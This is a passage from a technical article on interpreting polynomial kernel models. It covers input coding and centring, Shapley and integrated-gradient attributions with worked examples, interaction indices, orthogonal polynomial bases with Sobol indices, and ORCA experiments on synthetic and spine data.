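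I think both sides are right about different recodings. Marginality protects a model against shifts and changes of unit, the recodings analysts make most often and with the least thought. It does not protect against replacing x1 with x1 + x2 or with a ratio, and choosing which quantities to use requires knowledge of the subject. *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects*, a 2026 paper on combining the results of separate studies, takes a similar position. It adopts the marginality principle throughout but notes that the principle depends on the measurement scale and the type of model.

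### Evidence from wheat genetics

Marginality makes a least-squares fit independent of the origin, but it is not enough for a penalised model. Plant breeders met this problem when predicting traits such as yield from genetic markers. They usually have more markers than plants, so they penalise the squared coefficients, much as kernel ridge regression does. When their models included interactions, recoding a marker from −1, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 2 changed the predictions.

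Martini and colleagues traced the change to the penalty on single-marker terms. In their example with five individuals, when they penalised both the single markers and the interaction, the interaction coefficient was −0.48 in the original coding and −0.57 after centring. The prediction for the first individual changed from −0.46 to −0.27. When they penalised only the interaction, the coefficient was −0.57 in both codings and the predictions matched.

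This holds in general for a well-formulated model. If the penalty covers only the highest-degree coefficients, which a shift of origin can't change, the best-fitting function is the same from every origin. For the same reason, shifting the origin doesn't change the function fitted by a linear model with an unpenalised constant.

They then measured the effect on 599 lines of wheat, using yields from four environments and markers that recorded the presence or absence of a piece of DNA. They compared coding the markers as 0 and 1, as −0.5 and 0.5, and as centred values. For models with 50 to 150 markers, the interaction estimates from any two codings had average correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. In one environment, the correlation between the 0/1 and centred codings fell from 0.90 with 50 markers to 0.80 with 150. The correlations were lower with fewer lines, and with 50 markers and only 200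 lines the lowest was 0.68.

Single terms can change a lot even when the correlation is 0.8. The 150 markers with the largest separate effects gave 11,175 interactions to rank by size. One ranked 362nd in the 0/1 coding and 10,729th in the centred coding. Because the model is quadratic, rewriting it around a new origin would have left every interaction coefficient unchanged, which means that all of the changes came from refitting.

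None of the three codings was clearly more accurate overall. With 150 markers in the first environment, for example, predictions for held-out lines had a correlation of 0.49 with the real yields under both the 0/1 and the −0.5/0.5 coding. Martini and colleagues conclude that a model that writes out the interactions may be little easier to interpret than a kernel model that leaves them implicit.

Leaving the single-marker terms unpenalised removed the differences between codings, but this was possible only because the number of markers had been cut below the number of lines. In the two-point example, the same approach would give a purely linear model, since the linear terms could separate the two points without incurring a penalty.

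### Centring and standardising

Since some origin is needed, the usual choice is the mean of each input. For the two training points the means are 1.5 and 0. With u = x1 − 1.5, the running example becomes

f = 3u² + 6u·x2 + 11u + 13x2 − 3.75

The linear coefficients are now the slopes for an average case, which is at least close to the data. The constant is the score of that average case rather than the average score, which is zero over the two training points.

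Centring also changes how much each term contributes to the difference between the two training points' scores. The difference is 37, of which x1·x2 contributes 18 in the original coding. In the centred coding, x1 contributes 11, x2 contributes 26, and the square and product terms contribute nothing. Because an interaction's share of a difference depends on the origin, anyone who quotes that share has to state the origin too.

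Hao and Zhang give a reason to prefer the mean as the origin. In a quadratic model whose inputs are distributed symmetrically around their means, the centred linear coefficients equal those of the best purely linear approximation, so they describe each input's overall tendency as well as the slope at the mean. With skewed inputs, such as incomes, the two sets of coefficients generally differ.

Standardising also puts the inputs on a common scale, but that scale depends on the spread in a particular population. Two hospitals that standardise the same model with their own patients' records will get different lists of coefficients. The average case may also be impossible. For example, if 30% of patients smoke, the average patient has a smoking value of 0.3.

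Inputs can be coded differently for training and for explanation. The training coding affects the fitted function, so it can be chosen by cross-validation, like the degree or the offset. Once the model is fitted, substitution rewrites it exactly around any other point without retraining. A doctor might expand a model of disease risk around a healthy patient of typical age, so that each linear coefficient describes the effect of a small departure from good health. Choosing a baseline is a similar decision in methods that divide a prediction among features.

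## How interaction terms are divided among features

A list of terms is sometimes more than a reader wants. A bank that explains its decisions to applicants, for example, may prefer a single score for each feature. In the running example,

f(x) = 3x1² + 6x1·x2 + 2x1 + 4x2 − 13.5

the terms at (2,1) add 32 to the constant: 12 from x1², 12 from x1·x2, 4 from x1 and 4 from x2. The terms in one feature are easy to assign and give 16 to x1 and 4 to x2. The 12 from x1·x2 depends on both features, because it disappears if either is zero. Counting it in full for each gives 28 and 16, which add up to 44, and leaving it out gives a total of only 20. To reach 32, a rule has to divide the 12, and nothing in the polynomial supplies one.

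People who share the cost of a service face the same problem, and the best-known rules come from the game theory of cost sharing.

### Three rules applied to one monomial

The expansion of a cubic kernel can include the term 3x1²·x2, which equals 12 at (2,1). If a feature counts as absent when it is zero, the baseline (the reference input for the explanation) is (0,0).

To compute Shapley values, change the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. Credit each feature with the change in the output at its turn, and average over all possible orders. For p features, the score of feature j is

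φj = Σ |S|!·(p−|S|−1)!/p! · [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here S runs over the sets of features that leave out j, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. For 3x1²·x2, changing the first feature from zero to its actual value has no effect because the other is still zero, and changing the second adds 12. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half of the 12, or 6. A monomial with s distinct features stays at zero until all of them have their actual values. Each feature is last equally often, so each gets 1/s of the term, whatever its exponent.

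Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input. It adds up the change due to each feature along the way. With a zero baseline, the score is

IGj = xj · ∫ ∂f/∂xj(t·x) dt

where t runs from 0 to 1. On the way to (2,1), the input is (2t, t). The slope in x1 is 6x1·x2 = 12t², which averages 4 over the path, and multiplying by 2 gives 8. The slope in x2 is 3x1² = 12t², which also averages 4, and multiplying by 1 gives 4. In general, a feature with exponent e in a monomial of degree n gets e/n of the term.

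Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the input, without following a path. Both slopes are 12 at (2,1), so the scores are 24 and 12. Each feature's score is its exponent times the value of the whole term, so the scores add up to the term's degree times its value.

| Rule | Share of a monomial | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Equal for each distinct feature | 6 | 6 | 12 |
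| Integrated gradients | In proportion to the exponents | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Gradient times input | Exponent times the whole term | 24 | 12 | 36 |

All three rules are linear, so a polynomial's scores are the sums of the scores for its individual terms. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) extends this to smooth functions with a convergent Taylor series, as long as a method's scores for the successive Taylor polynomials approach its scores for the function.

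In the running example at (2,1), Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign 22 to x1 and 10 to x2. The two methods agree for any quadratic kernel model explained against a single baseline, because a mixed monomial of degree 2 always has equal exponents.

Gradient times input gives 40 for x1 and 16 for x2. The sum is 56 instead of 32 because the degree-2 terms count twice. These values are still useful for estimating the effect of small percentage changes. Raising x1 by 1% raises the score by about 0.40, and raising x2 by 1% raises it by about 0.16. If the kernel's offset c is zero, every term has degree d, and dividing the gradient-times-input values by d gives the integrated gradients exactly.

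The choice between equal and proportional shares matters from degree 3 on. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue for proportional shares using the function x1¹⁰⁰·x2 at (2,2). They find it intuitively wrong that Shapley values give each feature half of the total, while integrated gradients give x1 100/101 of it. Similarly, a 1% rise in x1 raises the term 3x1²·x2 by about 2%, twice as much as a 1% rise in x2.

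But there is also a case for equal shares, because setting either feature to zero removes the whole term, so neither is more necessary than the other. The exponent also depends on how the feature is recorded. If the dataset contains q = x1² in place of x1, the term becomes 3q·x2, and integrated gradients assign 6 to each feature. The Shapley values are both 6 under either coding, because they use only the outputs at the baseline, at the input and at mixtures of the two.

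Uniqueness theorems do not settle how to divide an interaction term among its features. The Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the models' scores. This theorem applies when each feature is either present or absent. Integrated gradients also uses the points in between, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list it as having versions of all four properties. The uniqueness claims in the original work on integrated gradients have counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), gives replacements, each of which uses a different set of properties to single out the method within a class of methods.

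### How the baseline changes the scores

The same prediction can also be explained relative to the negative training point, (1,−1), where the score is −18.5. The score is −13.5 at (2,−1) and 1.5 at (1,1). Changing x1 first adds 5, and then changing x2 adds 32. In the other order, changing x2 adds 20 and then changing x1 adds 17. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, which is 11 for x1 and 26 for x2.

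Changing the baseline from (0,0) to (1,−1) gives x2 the larger score instead of x1, even though the model and the input are the same. The first pair of scores accounts for the prediction being 32 higher than at (0,0), and the second accounts for it being 37 higher than at (1,−1).

The interaction accounts for most of the reversal. The term 6x1·x2 rises from −6 at the baseline to 12 at the input, and this increase of 18 is attributed entirely to x2. Changing x1 lowers the term by 6 when x2 is −1 and raises it by 6 when x2 is 1, so its average effect is zero. The features in a monomial therefore receive equal shares only when the monomial is zero at the baseline.

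One can restore the equal shares by moving the origin to the baseline, as in the previous section. With u = x1 − 1 and v = x2 + 1, the model is

f = 3u² + 6u·v + 2u + 10v − 18.5

At (2,1), where u = 1 and v = 2, the terms contribute 3, 12, 2 and 20. Splitting the 12 equally between the two features gives totals of 11 and 26 again.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take the baseline to represent the absence of the features, and warn that these methods may not suit a model that has no such input. A black image or an empty sentence might serve as this baseline. But no blood pressure value represents the absence of blood pressure, so for medical measurements the baseline can only be another patient, real or typical.

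### Background data, interventional and conditional

Instead of a single baseline, people often use a background dataset, such as the training set. One version computes the Shapley values with each background case as the baseline, then averages them. Here the two training points are (2,1) and (1,−1). For the input (2,1), the baseline (2,1) gives Shapley values of 0 and 0, and the baseline (1,−1) gives 11 and 26, so the averages are 5.5 and 13.

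Using the average training point, (1.5, 0), as the baseline gives 7.75 and 14.5 instead. The two calculations agree only for models without curvature or interactions.

The interventional version of the Shapley value averages over background cases. The conditional, or observational, version draws the absent features only from cases that match the input on the present features. In the training set, x1 = 2 occurs only with x2 = 1, so knowing either feature is enough to predict a score of 18.5, and the conditional version gives each feature half of that score.

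| Shapley values at (2,1) measured against | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| (1,−1) | 11 | 26 | 37 |
| The average training point, (1.5, 0) | 7.75 | 14.5 | 22.25 |
| Both training points, interventional | 5.5 | 13 | 18.5 |
| Both training points, conditional | 9.25 | 9.25 | 18.5 |

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, point out that such variants coexist despite the uniqueness theorem. The theorem fixes the scores only after someone defines the output for when a feature is absent. Besides the two averages, they describe a version that retrains the model on every subset of the features.

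Like partial dependence, the interventional version evaluates the model at combinations of feature values that the data may not contain, here (2,−1) and (1,1). The model could behave strangely there without anyone noticing, and the explanation would include that behaviour.

The conditional version avoids such combinations, but it can give credit to a feature the model ignores, as it did for body mass index in the test by Chen and colleagues. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, by Gevaert and Saeys (2024), treats this as a violation of the Functional Null axiom, which says that a feature gets zero attribution if the function does not depend on it.

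The interventional version is therefore better for someone who wants to know what a fitted polynomial computes, and it requires no random sampling. For example, dividing 6x1·x2 requires only the background averages of x1, x2 and x1·x2.

### Scores that keep interactions separate

Instead of dividing an interaction among features, one can report it as an entry of its own. The most direct way is the split that Van Belle and colleagues used for their plots, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the synergy function. For two features, the pair's entry is

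f(both present) − f(only x1) − f(only x2) + f(neither)

With a zero baseline, the split combines x1 with x1², and x1²·x2 with x1·x2², so it is slightly coarser than the list of terms.

Such a report can have an entry for every group of features, which is too many to read. Interaction indices therefore stop at a chosen order, usually pairs, and need a rule for monomials with more features than that. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the four Shapley properties, extended to groups, do not determine a unique index when the order is above 1. Each proposed index therefore adds a further requirement.

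Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, require that an interaction among more features than the maximum group size be divided only among groups of that maximum size. Suppose x1·x2·x3 contributes 12 and the explanation covers only single features and pairs. For each pair, their index averages the four-part difference above over random orderings of the features, with the features that precede both already present. For x1 and x2, this difference is 12 if x3 comes before both, which happens in a third of the orderings, and zero otherwise. Each pair therefore gets 4, and the single features get nothing.

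The older Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one combined player. x3 comes before the pair in half of the orderings, so each pair gets 6. Each single feature keeps its ordinary Shapley value of 4, so the entries add up to 30. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that an index whose entries do not add up to the total can exaggerate interactions or give them apparently wrong signs.

Faith-Shap chooses the scores by regression, so that for any subset of features, the scores inside it add up as closely as possible to the model's output with only that subset present. Tsai and colleagues call such scores faithful, meaning that they are a best approximation, whereas an expansion is faithful in the stricter sense that it is exact. For x1·x2·x3, each pair gets 6 and each feature gets −2. The negative scores keep the sums small for subsets that lack a feature, where the model's output is zero.

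The integrated Hessian applies integrated gradients twice. In a monomial of degree n whose features i and j have exponents ei and ej, the pair gets 2·ei·ej/n² of the term and feature i alone gets ei²/n². This table shows how each method handles a product of two features and a product of three, each worth 12, when it reports single features and pairs.

| Method | x1·x2: each feature | x1·x2: the pair | x1·x2·x3: each feature | x1·x2·x3: each pair |
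|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 12 | −2 | 6 |
| Integrated Hessian | 3 | 6 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap assign all of x1·x2 to the pair, so for a degree-2 model they reproduce the expansion around the baseline, with the x1 and x1² terms combined. The integrated Hessian assigns half of the product to single features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard this as a defect and propose a corrected version that divides a term as the integrated Hessian does only when the term has too many features.

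Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley–Taylor for favouring the largest groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that its pair scores also contain the effects of larger interactions, and note that a higher order reduces this but makes the explanation longer. Faith-Shap can give a score of −2 to a feature that appears only in a positive term, which a reader may struggle to interpret.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's "Sum of Powers" rule also uses exponents, dividing a term with three or more features among its pairs in proportion to each pair's total exponent. If x1²·x2·x3 has the value 12, the two pairs that include x1 get 4.5 each and the remaining pair gets 3, whereas Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 4. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best and recommend choosing one to suit the purpose. With a polynomial model, one can also report the few largest three-way terms undivided,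 which avoids having to choose a method for those terms.

### Shapley values from the dual form

With an expansion, one can calculate Shapley values by splitting each term among its features, without evaluating the model on every subset of the features. For some kernels, one can also calculate them from the support vectors without an expansion.

A degree-2 polynomial kernel is the simplest case. The slopes of a quadratic function change at a constant rate along a straight line, so their average over the path equals their value halfway. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore its distance from the baseline times the slope at the midpoint. Between (0,0) and (2,1), the midpoint is (1, 0.5), and the slopes from the dual form are

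2·(1 + 2.5)·(2, 1) − 2·(1 + 0.5)·(1, −1) = (11, 10)

Multiplying by the distances, 2 and 1, gives 22 and 10. For degrees 3 and 4, slopes at two suitably chosen points give the integrated gradients exactly, but these no longer equal the Shapley values.

Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije (2025), in *Support Vector-based Estimation of Multilinear Games for Feature Selection and Explanation*, train an SVM with a kernel designed for Shapley values:

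k(x,z) = (1 + x1z1)·(1 + x2z2)·…·(1 + xpzp) − 1

The kernel ∏ⱼ(1 + xⱼzⱼ) expands into every product of distinct features, with no squares, so it is the sum of the ANOVA kernels of all orders. With 30 features, the model has over a billion coefficients, but computing the kernel takes only one multiplication per feature beyond the products xⱼzⱼ. A variant limits how many features can interact.

With the two training points weighted +1 and −1, the model is x1 + 2x2 + 3x1·x2 plus a constant. Mohammadi and colleagues define a feature's importance as its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of each product that contains it. This gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for x1 and 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for x2.

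They show how to compute these numbers without listing the coefficients. Each support vector contributes its signed weight times its value for the feature times a weighted sum of the products of its other features. A product of m features has weight 1/(m + 1), and the empty product adds 1. For x1, the positive point gives 2·(1 + ½) = 3 and the negative point gives 1·(1 − ½) = 0.5, which is subtracted to leave 2.5. With many features, a recursive calculation builds the sum one feature at a time, so the work does not double with each new feature.

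These importances are the Shapley values for an input of all ones against a baseline of zero, so they depend on the features' units. At (2,1), the terms equal 2, 2 and 6, so each feature has a Shapley value of 5. Mohammadi and colleagues' supporting theorem assumes independent features with a mean of 1, although they argue that a different mean only rescales the estimates.

In their feature selection experiments, they generated 100 copies of each of three artificial datasets, with 1,000 cases per copy, and compared the average rank each method gave the relevant features. Their SVM did best on all three datasets. Lasso and recursive feature elimination, which relied on linear models, had trouble finding features that act through interactions.

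The method's good result on one dataset is surprising because the class there depends only on the squares of four features, and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Products of distinct features are then uncorrelated with the class, so a model without squares should have nothing to learn. On six real datasets, the rankings were compared by how quickly a random forest improved as features were added in ranked order. The method was best on three and close to the best on the others.

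Leaving out squared terms does no harm in the other application, explaining single predictions of any model, because each input there is 0 or 1, depending on whether a feature is present, and squaring changes neither number. On a neural network that classified film reviews, the SVM approximated the model with a mean squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.11 for SHAP and 0.12 for LIME. It took 129 seconds per explanation, compared with 310 for SHAP. On a random forest that predicted house prices, it had no advantage, with an error of 0.004 compared with 0.003 for LIME.

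*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) covers already trained models whose kernel is a product of one factor per feature. The Gaussian kernel has this form, but the ordinary polynomial kernel, (c + γ x·z)^d, does not because it sums over the features before taking the power.

PKeX-Shapley removes a feature by replacing its factor with 1. The output for any subset of features is then a weighted sum of shorter products, and the method reuses intermediate results across subsets. The total computation grows with the number of training points times the square of the number of features.

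With 10 features and 200 sampled subsets, a standard sampling estimate had a relative error of about 0.005 against the exact values. With 50 features, the relative error was above 9 with 200 subsets and still above 1 with 10,000, so sampled Shapley values can be mostly noise for datasets with many features.

In a test with 50 features, 17 of them relevant, PKeX-Shapley identified the relevant features as well as or better than several sampling methods. It took about 2 seconds per case, compared with about 30 for the sampling methods. This comparison is weaker evidence for its accuracy, because the sampling methods filled in absent features from 100 background cases and so estimated different quantities.

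*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a faster way to compute the same scores to a guaranteed precision. In its tests, PKeX-Shapley took 79 seconds per case with 1,000 features. With 5,000 features, PKeX-Shapley did not finish within 300 seconds, while the new method took 0.3 seconds on the same processor.

Replacing a factor with 1 is a choice of reference, even though Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet stress that their scores need no background data. In the multilinear kernel, the factor 1 + xjzj equals 1 when xj = 0, so removing a feature means setting it to zero. PKeX-Shapley then gives the same scores as dividing each term equally, which are 5 and 5 in the example at (2,1). A Gaussian factor equals 1 only when the input matches the training point on that feature, so removing the feature amounts to assuming that the input matches every training point on it at once. This is possible only if all the training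 points share the same value for that feature.

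## Reading coefficients in an orthogonal polynomial basis

Monomials can be strongly correlated with each other. When x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, x and x² have a correlation of 0.97, so raising one coefficient and lowering the other can leave the predictions almost unchanged. Orthogonal polynomials combine monomials into terms that are uncorrelated under a chosen distribution of the inputs. When a model is a sum of these polynomials, the squared coefficients show how much of the variation in the output each term accounts for.

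### How monomials overlap

Take the running example again:

f(x) = 3x1² + 6x1·x2 + 2x1 + 4x2 − 13.5

Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly distributed, x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. The score then has a variance of 59.5. The variances of the individual terms are 16 for 6x1·x2, 12.8 for 3x1², 5.3 for 4x2 and 1.3 for 2x1, which add up to 35.5. The remaining 24 comes from covariance between terms, with 16 from x1·x2 and x2 and 8 from x1² and x1. The polynomial does not determine how to divide this shared variance between the two terms in each pair.

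Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, describe the standard way to remove the overlap. Start with the powers 1, x, x² and so on, and subtract from each the part that the earlier ones can predict. Then scale what remains so that its average square is 1. For an input spread evenly between −1 and 1, this produces the normalised Legendre polynomials, which begin

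p0(x) = 1, p1(x) = √3·x, p2(x) = ½√5·(3x² − 1)

The product of any two different polynomials in an orthogonal basis averages to zero over the input distribution, so a different distribution requires different polynomials. For a standard normal input, they are the Hermite polynomials, and the one of degree 2 is (x² − 1)/√2.

With several independent inputs, multiplying one polynomial per feature gives the mixed terms, such as p1(x1)·p1(x2) = 3x1·x2. These products don't overlap with one another or with the single-feature terms. If both inputs in the running example are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the function becomes

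f = −12.5 + 1.15·p1(x1) + 0.89·p2(x1) + 2.31·p1(x2) + 2·p1(x1)·p1(x2)

The predictions are unchanged. The constant is now the average score, and the variance is the sum of the squares of the other coefficients, 4/3 + 4/5 + 16/3 + 4 = 11.47.

### Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

Adding up the terms that contain the same features gives the functional ANOVA of the model. For two features it has the form

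f = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

Here f0 is the average score. With independent inputs, f1 is the average score at a given x1 minus f0, f2 is the same for x2, and f12 is what remains of the score after subtracting f0, f1 and f2. In the example, f1 is 3x1² + 2x1 − 1, f2 is 4x2 and f12 is 6x1·x2. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces this construction to Hoeffding in 1948 and gives the formula for any number of features.

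The Sobol index of a part is its share of the total variance. In the example, x1 alone has 18.6%, x2 alone has 46.5% and the interaction has 34.9%. A feature's total Sobol index also includes every interaction that contains it, which gives 53.5% for x1 and 81.4% for x2. (With two independent features, the interaction's Sobol index is the same number as Friedman's H².)

These percentages depend on both the function and the distribution. If x1 runs from 0 to 2 instead, the same function gives 37.2%, 56.1% and 6.7%. The interaction part becomes 6(x1 − 1)·x2, whose variance is still 4, but the separate effects are much larger. For example, the average slope in x2 rises from 4 to 10.

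| Measure for the running example | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared feature-space weights | 29.7% | 21.6% | 48.6% |
| Variance, both inputs from −1 to 1 | 18.6% | 46.5% | 34.9% |
| Variance, x1 from 0 to 2 | 37.2% | 56.1% | 6.7% |

Functional ANOVA is closely related to the baselines and background data used for Shapley values. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) treats a single baseline, a marginal distribution and a conditional distribution as three versions of functional ANOVA, each influenced more by the feature distribution than the one before. When the inputs are independent, dividing each interaction part equally among its features gives the Shapley values. With x1 between 0 and 2, the parts at (2,1) are 10 for x1, 10 for x2 and 6 for the interaction, so each feature gets 13. Together they raise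 the score by 26, from its average of −7.5 to 18.5.

Engineers call the same expansion polynomial chaos and use it to study how uncertain inputs affect a simulation. Estimating Sobol indices by random sampling typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of runs, which is too many for a slow simulator. *Global sensitivity analysis using polynomial chaos expansions* (Sudret, 2008) proposed fitting an orthogonal expansion as a fast substitute for the simulator and computing the indices directly from its coefficients. Le Gratiet and colleagues suggest two to three simulator runs per coefficient to fit the expansion. The indices then describe the substitute, which only approximates the simulator. A polynomial kernel model is already a polynomial, so converting it to an orthogonal basis adds no approximation error.

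### A kernel made of orthogonal polynomials

Soto-Larrosa and colleagues build the orthogonal polynomials into the kernel. For one feature, their kernel is

K(x,z) = p0(x)·p0(z) + p1(x)·p1(z) + … + pn(x)·pn(z)

and for several features they multiply these one-feature kernels together. The number n limits the power of each feature instead of the total degree. With two features and n = 2, the model can include a term in x1²·x2², which has degree 4.

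Multiplying out this kernel gives one term for each product of polynomials, and the constant in front of every term is 1. For a product P, the coefficient of the trained SVM is

c = Σ αi yi P(xi)

In this basis, the raw coefficient therefore equals the feature-space weight. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues' method, Orthogonal Representation Contribution Analysis (ORCA), computes for this kernel the shares of squared weights introduced earlier.

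ORCA groups the terms by each combination of degree and interaction order, and gives shares for single features and for pairs. Its summary numbers are the average interaction order weighted by the squared coefficients, the degree with the largest share, and the lowest degrees at which the running total of shares reaches 90%, 95% and 99%.

The squared coefficients add up to the squared norm that training penalises, and each one's share of that sum is also its share of the score's variance under the distribution that defines the polynomials. The constant term has a coefficient of zero, because p0 is the same at every support vector and the signed weights αi yi sum to zero. The remaining terms have mean zero and are uncorrelated under that distribution, so the variance of the score is the sum of their squared coefficients. Adding the SVM's separate constant b doesn't change the variance. ORCA's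 share for a feature on its own is therefore its Sobol index, and the share for all terms containing the feature is its total Sobol index.

Ordinary polynomial kernels lack this property, as the table above shows. Even with the orthogonal kernel, the equality holds only under the reference distribution for the chosen polynomials. For Legendre polynomials, the inputs in that distribution are independent and each is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, but the training data may be distributed quite differently.

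### Four problems with matched accuracy

To test ORCA, Soto-Larrosa and colleagues created four classification problems with two inputs and 1,200 training cases each. A case belongs to the positive class if a known expression is above its median. They trained an SVM on each problem with Legendre polynomials, n = 2 and C = 1. The table compares each expression's interaction share, calculated from its coefficients, with the share in the trained model.

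| Problem | Expression behind the labels | Support vectors | Interaction share, expression | Interaction share, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1(x1) + 0.8p1(x2) | 76 | 0% | 18.6% |
| 2 | p2(x1) + 0.8p1(x2) | 124 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.8p1(x1) + 0.8p1(x2) + 0.8p1(x1)·p1(x2) | 95 | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| 4 | p1(x1)·p1(x2) | 185 | 100% | 99.8% |

Soto-Larrosa and colleagues built the test sets so that all four SVMs would have an accuracy of exactly 90%. They selected 500 cases on each side of each fitted boundary and assigned the labels so that 50 on each side were wrong. The SVMs learned four different problems, so matching structures would have been surprising.

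Degree alone does not distinguish a curve in one variable from an interaction between variables. The degree-2 terms have the largest share in both Problem 2 and Problem 4, but they describe a curve in x1 in the first and an interaction in the second. The SVM's shares in Problem 2 also closely match those in the expression, with 60.3% for x1 alone and 39.3% for x2 alone, compared with 61% and 39%.

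In Problem 1, the labels come from a weighted sum of x1 and x2 with no interaction, yet interactions account for 18.6% of the fitted model, nearly all of it at degree 3. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues conclude that ORCA describes the fitted SVM and does not simply recover the rule behind the labels.

The two training points of the running example show how such an interaction can arise. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues rescale real inputs so that the training values run from −1 to 1, which turns the points into (1,1) and (−1,−1). With Legendre polynomials and n = 2, any term with the same value at both points cancels. Giving the points signed weights of +1 and −1 leaves

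| Term | Coefficient | Squared coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| p1(x1) | 3.46 | 12 |
| p1(x2) | 3.46 | 12 |
| p2(x1)·p1(x2) | 7.75 | 60 |
| p1(x1)·p2(x2) | 7.75 | 60 |

Interactions account for 120/144 (83%) of the total, although x1 + x2 alone would separate the points. Each of the four terms changes sign between the two points, and using all of them gives the smallest penalty. The kernel excludes x1³ and x2³, so every term of degree 3 is an interaction. The labels in Problem 1 also reverse when both inputs change sign (apart from a small shift in the median), so the same mechanism probably explains its 18.6%.

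Written in monomials, the two-point model is

45x1²·x2 + 45x1·x2² − 9x1 − 9x2

plus a constant. The coefficient of x1 is negative, but the orthogonal expansion gives x1 a positive effect. Under the reference distribution x2² averages ⅓, so 45x1·x2² behaves on average like 15x1. Adding the −9x1 leaves 6x1, which is what 3.46·p1(x1) equals.

### One dataset and five sets of polynomials

The double-spiral test is a better comparison because all the models learn the same data. The two classes lie on interleaved spirals, with 200 points for training and 100 for testing. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues fixed n at 8 after trying values from 1 to 16. At lower values the boundary didn't follow the spirals closely, and at 12 and above it developed extra ripples. They then trained five SVMs that differed only in their polynomials.

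Four of the SVMs classified 97% of the test points correctly, and the fifth classified 99%. The share of pairwise interactions ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, so the two inputs matter mainly in combination. This is expected when the class depends on a point's angle as well as its distance from the centre.

Each set of polynomials has its own reference distribution, so the measure of interactions changes along with the model. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that the five SVMs rely on interactions to different extents. The last column below applies three of these measures to the running example, where the function stays fixed.

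| Polynomials | Reference distribution on −1 to 1 | Pair share, spiral SVM | Interaction share, running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gegenbauer | Concentrated in the middle | 70% | 19% |
| Legendre | Even | 80% | 35% |
| Chebyshev | Concentrated near the ends | 87% | 45% |

The fixed function's share varies even more than the spiral share, and in the same order. A product of two inputs is large only when both are far from zero, so a distribution concentrated near the ends gives the product more weight. Some of the difference between the spiral SVMs may therefore come from the distributions used to calculate the shares. Converting all five fitted models to Legendre polynomials before calculating the shares would remove this effect. The conversion is exact because every set of polynomials with n = 8 can represent the same functions.

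The other two sets of polynomials have lopsided reference distributions that are mirror images of each other. Both give a pair share of 83%, but about 39% of their total falls on even degrees, compared with less than 2% for the three symmetric sets. Rotating the double spiral by 180 degrees roughly exchanges the classes, so a symmetric basis needs almost only odd degrees. Each polynomial in the lopsided sets mixes odd and even powers. The choice of basis can thus make a profile by degree look quite different even when the underlying pattern is the same.

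### High-order interactions in spine data

The real-data test uses records of 310 patients, of whom 210 have a slipped disc or spondylolisthesis, in which one vertebra slides over another. The inputs are six measurements of the pelvis and lower spine. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues chose among 5,070 combinations of settings by cross-validation on 207 patients and selected n = 2. The resulting SVM classified 83.5% of the remaining 103 patients correctly. Calling every patient abnormal would have scored 68%.

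Interactions among three or more measurements have 80% of the squared norm. This is not strong evidence that the diagnosis depends on complicated combinations, because most of the coefficients belong to such interactions. With six inputs and n = 2, there are 728 coefficients besides the constant, and 656 of them, or 90%, involve three or more features.

| Interaction order | Number of coefficients | Share of coefficients | Share of squared norm |
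|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 60 | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 160 | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 240 | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 192 | 26.4% | 20.4% |
| 6 | 64 | 8.8% | 5.6% |

It is natural to compare each order's share of the total squared coefficients with its share of the number of coefficients. If points drawn from the reference distribution were given random signed weights, every coefficient would have the same average square, so orders three and above, which contain about 90% of the coefficients, would have about 90% of the total. Their share is smaller in the fitted model, where the average square of a single-feature coefficient is more than four times that of a coefficient of order three or above.

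The 80% still matters for explaining this SVM, because plots of one and two features would leave out that much of the variance in its score under the reference distribution. But it is poor evidence that the disease involves high-order interactions, because the kernel supplied so many of the high-order terms. Training a model limited to pairwise interactions and comparing its accuracy with the SVM's would test that claim more directly.

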